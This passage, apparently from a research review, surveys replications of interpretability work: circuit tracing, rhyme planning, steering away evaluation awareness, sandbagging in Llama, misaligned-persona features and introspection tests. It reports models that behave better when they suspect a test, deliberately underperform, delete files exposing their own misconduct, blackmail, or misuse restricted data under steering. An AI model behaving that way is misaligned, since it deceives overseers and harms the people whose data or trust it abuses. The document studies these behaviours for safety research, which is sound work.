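where a_s is the source's strength and w is the weight connecting the two. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading to it. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 1.5 from a Texas feature, 0.4 from a Dallas feature and 0.6 from an error node. Its total input is 2.5, of which the Texas feature supplies 60% and the error 24%.

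The full graph can have millions of edges, so the fourth step is to prune it. A node's influence along a path is the product of the shares along that path. If the Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to the "Austin" feature, which in turn supplies half of the input to the output "Austin", the Texas feature's influence along this path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The pruning algorithm adds up each node's influence over all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total, typically a tenth of all nodes. Researchers then group similar features by hand, such as those related to Texas.

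### Constrained patching

The graph describes the replacement model, which could produce the same output as Claude through a different mechanism. The last step is therefore to inhibit or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Each cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so removing one can subtract the same effect twice, as can removing SAE features at several layers. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3, and the original model's layer 3 produces its 1 in response to layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 already removes the 1 at layer 3, so subtracting 1 at layer 3 as well lowers that layer's output by 2 in total.

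Constrained patching avoids this. For a chosen range of layers, the researcher takes each MLP's output from an unaltered run, subtracts the feature's contribution, and holds the MLP's output at the resulting value. Layer 3's output then falls by exactly 1. Later layers run normally, except that the attention patterns stay fixed.

The method confirms some of the graph's edges almost automatically. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, inhibiting A will nearly always weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights for that step. The informative test is whether C and the word also change.

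Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after the edit. Setting features to zero often changed Claude's output too little, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original strength. They also tended to report the range of layers with the largest effect. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its size.

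### The open version

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for the method that participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released. The library computes a graph from a prompt, displays it and lets users change features. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and users can also run it on Neuronpedia for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

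The library first used per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the MLP output at their own layer. These included Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and new ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma and Llama models followed, but the largest had 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

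The library's default intervention also differs from Anthropic's. It uses iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the edited range in response to the edit. This includes knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but errors can build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes. The library also supports constrained patching, which is the better choice for repeating the Claude experiments closely.

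In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of this work. It compares cross-layer and per-layer transcoders by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input through features rather than errors. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher, though not dramatically, even when both kinds had roughly the same number of parameters. Results on Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

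Cross-layer transcoders also give shorter paths than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read but can hide steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, and if the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is misleading.

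The main practical drawback of cross-layer features is memory use, because each one needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. The reviewers tried designs that use less memory, but better reconstruction did not reliably give better graphs. Adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders lowered their reconstruction error on GPT-2 without raising the replacement score. Cross-layer designs are still improving. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score 0.04 higher when the number of active features can vary across layers than when it is fixed for each layer.

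### From Dallas to Austin on Gemma

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph contained an intermediate group of Texas features. The joint review found the same two steps in Gemma-2-2B, where features for Texas activated features that promote "Austin". Gemma's graph also had a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

Hanna and colleagues tested the two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They took California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.303.

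The experiment reproduces the qualitative result on Claude and shows that Gemma's later layers can take a state and produce its capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on Texas, because it inserted another state at ten times its normal strength. Setting the Texas features to zero without inserting anything would better test whether the shortcut alone is enough to produce "Austin".

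A second experiment changed the language of an answer without changing its topic. Gemma normally continued "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value throughout the continuation, Gemma switched to English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This would be expected if the model represents language and topic separately. Both experiments are single demonstrations with strong negative edits, so they don't establish how often the method works.

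### Clauses and years

There is less evidence from interventions for two other replications. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", depending on whether "the file" belongs to the first clause or begins the second. According to the joint review, Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama 3.2 1B that represent the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence. Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment, but the review gives no figures for the effect.

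Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a task that researchers could already explain. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had identified neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and looked for the most influential ones on this prompt.

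Some features did promote larger numbers, but they differed from the neurons in the earlier explanation. One promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the war began in 1711. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which is irrelevant to the task, and a fourth promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong.

Goodfire measured what each feature directly adds to the scores of possible years, but did not ablate or steer any features. The study therefore supports the claim that transcoders find relevant features, but it doesn't test whether GPT-2 needs those features or whether the graph correctly shows how they interact. Goodfire also selected the features using a single prompt, which may explain why some look like special cases.

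### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

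Edits to the features affected the last word only when made at the newline. On a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word there made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same opening to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They used Gemma Scope SAEs for the MLP outputs and set two conditions for a planning feature. First, its decoder direction must promote a word that appears later. Second, subtracting that direction early must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later word, and remove the later word.

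No feature met both conditions. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, which suggests that Gemma chose the rhyme at the last moment. The result is not conclusive, because the SAEs came from the base model and the first condition would miss a plan whose features don't directly promote the word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the newline more thoroughly, using six cross-layer transcoders on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote rather than from attribution graphs, so this was not an exact replication. When the prompt ended just before the rhyme, inserting a new rhyme word worked only at the last token or the one before it. Random features had much smaller effects, but these were also largest near the end. The location may therefore only show where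 an edit most influences the next word.

Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline, so that the model had to write a whole line. On Gemma-2-2B, the inserted word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where the inserted word was "around" and the original rhyme remained. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose only from 21 to 38 of 720, and the increase was no longer significant after Jacopin excluded lines that ended with the inserted word.

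In a further experiment without transcoders, Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the newline's entire activation from one to the other at every layer. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the edit. This is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B doesn't rely on the newline for its rhymes. It doesn't rule out planning, because the original rhyme word was still in the prompt and the model could have taken the rhyme from there.

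Jacopin's results also depend heavily on which feature is inserted. With one transcoder for Qwen3-0.6B, inserting one feature multiplied the inserted word's baseline probability by 3.5, while inserting another multiplied it by 33,860. Even the larger effect raised the probability to only 0.009, compared with 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. Jacopin attributes such differences to the transcoders, but the Qwen transcoders came from a different source, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the transcoder.

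### Larger models and shorter plans

Planning may appear only in larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used per-layer transcoders to study Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words before it.

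For each couplet, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead. For comparison, the largest model normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and had the steered model finish each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered line had not prepared for that rhyme any better than the original had. The graphs suggested that the model mostly looked back for the rhyme near the end of the line. It therefore mostly lacked Claude's reported behaviour, in which the whole line leads up to the chosen word.

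Other work suggests that model size and family both matter. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the newline could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, an SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active on the rhyme word and on the newline after it. A similar feature in Llama did not distinguish that rhyme from others at the newline.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations and compared their accuracy at the newline with their accuracy at the first token of the next line. The largest gap at any layer grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. This result comes from probes, so it still needs a causal test, which Gemma Scope 2's transcoders for the 27B model would allow.

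Open models do plan over shorter distances. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found accountant features already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely when it was the correct article. Multiplying them by five helped models that had wrongly chosen "a", while multiplying random active features did not.

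When the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, so the accountant features must work largely through later features that promote "an". This experiment is a stronger replication of Anthropic's approach than the Dallas example, because it covers many prompts, includes a random control and tests an intermediate step. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features and responded to the same edits.

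Nainani and colleagues found planning in code as well. They examined 60 programming tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B had solved, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 didn't clearly fit either category. In one planning task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature promoted the "1" that would later select this element, and suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket early and fail the task. They excluded cases where steering produced nonsense, but a strong edit can also break a program while leaving it readable, so some of the 13 may not involve a plan.

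### What the graphs miss

The joint review found that error nodes were often so common that researchers couldn't trace the important circuits. An error node contributes to later features but has no inputs, so researchers can't trace a circuit back past it. The same problem occurred on Claude when someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so Anthropic's researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused.

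Transcoders can also split a single structure in the model into separate features. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup-table features, each of which activates for a particular combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

Editing these features changes the model's answer, so they aren't mere artefacts. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The lookup table is therefore a useful description of part of the computation, and the helix may describe how the entries fit together.

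Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not a general procedure for adding any two numbers. Researchers would have to compare graphs for many related prompts to find that procedure, and the reviewers had no established way to merge the graphs.

The graphs also don't explain where the model attends, because attention patterns are held fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

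Newer graphs include attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs add nodes for sparse attention features and list the pairs of features that make one token position attend to another. This could supply the missing step in the "Sally" example, but the published description doesn't include interventions to test such explanations.

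Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer connections between token positions than in the original. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

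## Can the suppression of evaluation awareness be reproduced?

Researchers have partly reproduced the suppression of evaluation awareness. Steering open-weight models away from the idea of being tested can make them mention tests less often, and sometimes changes what they do. But on GLM-5, a Chinese model, steering with vectors unrelated to testing changed behaviour about as much. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model had been acting on its awareness of the test.

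### Why testers want to suppress it

Many safety tests place a model in an invented situation, such as handling a company's email and finding a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is stated if the model writes that it may be in a test, and unstated if it shows only in the model's internal activity.

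Stated awareness appears to affect behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that covert misbehaviour rose when they removed mentions of a test from models' written reasoning, and fell when they added such mentions. But editing the text can't remove awareness that a model never states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into sentences and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

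*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppressing the awareness is one way to estimate this effect.

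### The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often as training progressed. On synthetic honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the rate rose from 20% to 80%, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. These scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training.

To look for an internal counterpart, Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared feature strengths in an early training snapshot with those in the final model. On the misalignment tests, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most. The researchers chose four features this way, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They found six more by less systematic methods,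 such as checking which features were active when Claude mentioned a test. One of these was labelled "living in a simulation or dream".

They also made four contrast vectors, each by subtracting the activation at the end of one prompt from the activation at the end of another. In one pair, one prompt introduced a fictional scenario and the other a real one. In another pair, one prompt described the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation and the other described it as having a conversation with a user.

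The researchers suppressed each vector by steering in the opposite direction at every token position, which, like negative clamping, does more than remove a feature. They scaled the ten SAE vectors to the same length, set relative to the average activation, but left the contrast vectors at different lengths. They tuned the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts.

| Test | Unaltered model mentions a test | Unaltered model misbehaves | Misbehaviour under suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
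|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced mentions of a test. The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. Suppressing most of the vectors led to misaligned actions on either none of the prompts or 1% to 5% of them, and the maximum was 8% to 9%. On the sabotage test, a few percent is only one or a few cases, which could be due to chance.

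As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough by itself to make Claude misbehave. The control is less convincing for the contrast vectors, because their lengths didn't match those of the random features.

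In one scenario, Claude could delete files that would expose its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which Claude usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

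Anthropic also suppressed the vectors during longer audits, in which another model plays the tester. Suppressing two of them, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the vector for fictional versus real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The largest effects far exceeded those of random features. Claude mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals. In one audit, it trained a model on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy. A well-behaved model should have more reason to leave the data alone if it believes they are real. Either Claude had been reminded of its principles when it suspected a test, as Anthropic suspects, or the edit weakened something else.

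In an earlier, more sensitive snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing almost any of the vectors eliminated mentions of a test. Under suppression, that snapshot sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. The final model never did, so its better behaviour can't all come from recognising tests.

Anthropic used the earlier snapshot to check whether the features matter without steering. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had strengthened in training distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain at most a small part of the variation in behaviour.

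### Why later Claude models gave different results

When Anthropic repeated the suppression on Claude Opus 4.5, mentions of a test became less frequent but misaligned behaviour hardly changed. A researcher who develops such steering for open models tentatively suggested that the model's good behaviour may have depended less on suspecting a test, because Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled honeypots.

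The same researcher pointed out that Anthropic had steered only the middle layer and hadn't reduced mentions of a test to zero, so some unstated awareness might have survived. Steering at several layers might remove more of it. But even eliminating the mentions wouldn't show that the awareness was gone, because a vector can stop a model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognizing them.

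According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the vector for testing versus conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits of Opus 4.6. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic has since also ablated test-related content in the J-space of Sonnet 4.5.

### Deliberate underperformance in Llama

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, first checked whether the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B distinguishes tests from real use internally. Given one prompt of each kind, a linear probe at layer 23 ranked them correctly about 82% of the time. Ranking by prompt length alone was correct 58% of the time, and chance is 50%. In four datasets designed to study deception, the probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

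They then studied sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A system prompt told Llama to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and the researchers tried to restore its accuracy by steering. They used the probes and 15 features from Goodfire's SAE at layer 50. Five of these features related to sandbagging, deception or evaluation awareness, five to truthfulness and expertise, and five to unrelated subjects. The researchers measured success as

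recovery = (steered accuracy − sandbagged accuracy) / (normal accuracy − sandbagged accuracy)

| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.6% | 100% |
| Told to underperform | 15.6% | 0% |
| Best probe steering | Below 18% | Below 5% |
| Best SAE feature | About 26% | 25% |
| Prompt also tells Llama that it is deployed | About 51% | 83% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 22% |

The last row, which is not from the study, makes the SAE result look much weaker. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama scored below that because it was avoiding right answers. Steering that only disrupted this avoidance would recover about 22% without revealing any hidden knowledge. A feature for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection to testing, recovered 21.8%. Features for answering multiple-choice questions were also among the most effective.

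The experiment also differs from Anthropic's in its starting point. Llama underperformed because the researchers told it to, whereas Claude behaved well on the honeypots by default. This may be why a sentence in the prompt worked so well on Llama. A model that concealed its abilities for its own reasons might not believe the sentence.

### Steering awareness up and down in other open models

Many open models show little stated awareness to suppress. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined a range of them in scenarios where an AI agent could misbehave, and found that most almost never mentioned a test. The plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario did. Removing instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

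The same study tried nine contrast vectors on Kimi-K2.5, which showed the most evaluation awareness of the models surveyed. Four of these were copied from Anthropic's system cards. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmful behaviour along with awareness. A new vector, based on nudging the model towards awareness of a test, could raise or lower awareness, but harmful behaviour decreased at every strength. If awareness had been restraining Kimi, lowering it should have made the model more harmful. The study suggests that this vector mainly controls whether Kimi mentions a test.

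*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also used a model trained to behave differently in tests. It separated the vector for recognising a test from the one for choosing the corresponding action. Steering towards recognition made the model behave more as it was trained to in tests, but it did not mention being tested proportionally more often. Unstated awareness can therefore affect behaviour, at least in a model trained to act on it.

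Steering a model towards evaluation awareness can change its behaviour even when steering away from it has little effect. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B away from awareness barely changed how often it showed self-preservation bias. Steering towards awareness reduced that rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the frequency of words associated with awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. The model may already have treated most of the prompts as real, leaving little awareness to suppress.

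*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards awareness also made Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models mention tests more often, although the size of the effect depended on the model. The steering direction had some effect at every stage of Olmo 3's training, including in the base model. Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some layers and strengths, so the usable range can be narrow, as with the Eiffel Tower feature on Llama 8B.

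An informal post from July 2026 describes the closest reproduction with a pretrained SAE suite, using Gemma 3 27B and Gemma Scope 2. The author chose features by contrasting similar sentences. In an example for another concept, contrasting "I unplugged his life support" with "I unplugged his console" removes features for unplugging. The author used ten such pairs, each in a different language, and kept only the features common to all ten, which also removes features specific to English or to one sentence structure.

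The resulting features were more active on the more contrived of four equally long scenarios, which the author had ranked by realism beforehand. Suppressing the features reportedly made Gemma's behaviour more honest, meaning closer to how it would act if the situation were real, without making its replies incoherent. But the post gives few figures and describes no matched control, so it is better evidence that such features exist than that suppressing them reveals Gemma's real behaviour.

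### A real situation or a different model?

Suppressing evaluation awareness is useful to testers only if the altered model behaves as the original would in a situation it believed was real. The edit might also weaken the model's principles or impair its reasoning, in which case its behavior would differ from the original's.

Suppose an activation has one entry for recognising a test and one for caution about causing harm, and a test prompt produces (1, 1). Subtracting a vector that represents only recognition, (1, 0), gives (0, 1), so the model stays cautious and treats the situation as real. Subtracting a vector that represents both, (1, 1), gives (0, 0). Both edits would stop the model from mentioning a test, but only the second would remove its caution.

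Anthropic can't rule out that its vectors mix the two, but considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't refer to good or bad behaviour. Results on an open model show why neutral prompts are not enough to rule out mixing. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) used 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:". On a test of harmful agent tasks, steering towards deployment reduced mentions of a test from 14.0% to 11.0% and refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%. Changing selected neurons reduced mentions of a test far more while keeping the refusal rate similar, so steering probably didn't reduce refusals only by lowering awareness.

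One control is to steer with contrast vectors unrelated to tests. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's news summary of the work, describes a vector made from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to frequent mentions of a test and no blackmail. The bookshelf vector affected blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation versus deployment did.

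The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real sensitivity to tests, but their own result means random directions may be too easy a control. The difference between two sentences probably lies along directions the model uses, while a random direction mostly doesn't. A related experiment fits this explanation. The post *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes steering a Qwen model towards the idea that a program rather than a person would grade its work. A reader who repeated the experiment reported in the comments that the vector raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random vector raised it only to 24. A fairer control would use vectors from many unrelated pairs of sentences, with the same length as the vector under study.

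Another control is to train a model to behave differently in tests, so that researchers know what it should do once they suppress its awareness. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* reports this experiment on a version of Llama Nemotron 49B. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* explains that the model learned to write type hints, which are optional labels for data types in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any interaction with a fictional company called Wood Labs as an evaluation.

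Steering made the model act as if it were deployed, even during a test. The researchers had computed the vector from the original model, before it learned to write type hints in tests, so the vector couldn't simply encode that habit. This is the strongest evidence from an open model that suppression can recover deployment behaviour. But type hints are harmless, and training may have linked them to test recognition in a simpler way than Claude's principles are linked to it.

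In a later variation, the researcher made the model begin its reply with code. The model then no longer used type hints more often in tests than in deployment, but steering still changed how often it used them. The vector may therefore affect type hints through something other than evaluation awareness.

Results from the same kind of model show that researchers can't judge suppression by what the model writes. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled a Nemotron model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. The model's rate of using type hints was still 7.0 percentage points higher in tests. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

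Another control would apply the same steering to prompts that the model already takes as real. In the worked example, such a prompt produces (0, 1). The model hasn't recognised a test, so subtracting (1, 0) leaves its caution unchanged, while subtracting (1, 1) removes that caution. If misbehaviour increases as much on these prompts as on tests, suppressed awareness can't be the main cause. The type-hint variation comes closest to this control on an open model, but it doesn't measure harmful behaviour.

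### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen

Work on misaligned personas is similar but has a clearer reference point, because researchers can compare an altered model with the model before it became misaligned. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI used an SAE to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that helps explain this.

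*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly repeats the work on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained SAEs on the original models, then trained the models on bad medical advice. For each layer, they averaged each model's activations just before its reply and subtracted the original model's average from the misaligned model's. From the 200 features whose decoder directions were closest to this difference, they picked ten per model by reading examples and testing the effect of steering.

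One Llama feature fired on requests to play an evil character, and steering with it made the model describe plans for destruction. Qwen had features for sarcasm and cruelty. The researchers then set each model's ten features to zero at one layer and sampled 64 replies to each of eight questions. This made misaligned replies significantly less common but didn't eliminate them, and the text remained coherent.

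Setting the features to zero is ablation in the strict sense, unlike the suppression of evaluation awareness. The result carried over to the open models even though their SAEs had only about 131,000 features, while OpenAI's had 2.1 million and was trained on the base model with 200 times as many tokens. The post compares how much training strengthened the chosen features and 100 random ones, but reports no ablation of matched features. The Llama features also strengthened considerably in a model trained on good medical advice, so their growth isn't specific to misalignment.

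OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies features with the opposite role. Some relate to giving explanations or advice, and strengthening them makes a misaligned model behave better. Misalignment may therefore involve losing helpful features as well as gaining harmful ones, which could be one reason removing ten persona features didn't fully restore Llama or Qwen.

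## Do the introspection and emotion experiments carry over?

Both experiments carry over in part. Several open models can report that someone has altered their activations, although they often name the wrong concept. Open models also have emotion vectors that resemble Claude's, but in the two closest replications, steering with them barely changed the model's choices.

Neither Claude study relied on an SAE. Both used concept vectors, which researchers compute by averaging activations, so a repetition doesn't depend on a dictionary having the right feature. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words:

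v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

If "bread" gives (5, 2) and the other words average (3, 2), the vector v is (2, 0). The subtraction removes what the prompts share, such as the request for an explanation. Injecting the concept means steering with v.

### Injected thoughts in Claude

Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer. The first part of the question is more informative because injecting a bread vector makes any model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make a model say "yes".

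An answer counted as a success only if Claude said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, claimed detection before mentioning the concept, and remained coherent. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, no publicly released Claude model claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

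The experiment tests whether Claude's answer depends on the injection in the right way, not whether Claude experiences anything. Injections didn't make Claude more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then they worked in only 9 of 100 trials.

### Two results on the same Llama model

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. In the trials, the researcher injected vectors for love and for text in capital letters at layer 84 of 126, at five strengths from 5 to 18. A Claude model applied the four conditions. At low strengths Llama wrote coherently without mentioning the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100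 also failed.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a positive result on the same model with 821 concepts. Llama claimed to detect a thought in 31.7% of trials when they injected a concept at layer 30, but in only 4.3% at layer 70. It had no false alarms in 50 control trials. These rates cover only coherent answers, and coherence dropped sharply at late layers.

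The choice of layer could therefore explain much of the disagreement. The independent researcher had copied the relative depth that worked best on Claude, but that depth works poorly on Llama. At layer 80, Llama detected a thought and named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers. Even if every answer were coherent, that rate would yield only about three successes in 400 trials, so finding none isn't surprising. The researcher also tested only two concepts, on a model compressed to 8-bit numbers.

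Strict scoring also contributed, because it requires a model both to detect an injected thought and to name its concept, two abilities that Lederman and Mahowald found to be largely separate. Even at layer 30, Llama named the right concept in only 12.9% of trials. For Qwen3-235B, the other model they tested, 75% of wrong guesses were "apple". When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected thoughts about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections at later layers. Correct names may therefore come largely from the vector steering the answer.

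### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a softer measure on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, recording the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of asking for a full answer. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked about it.

With a plain question, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

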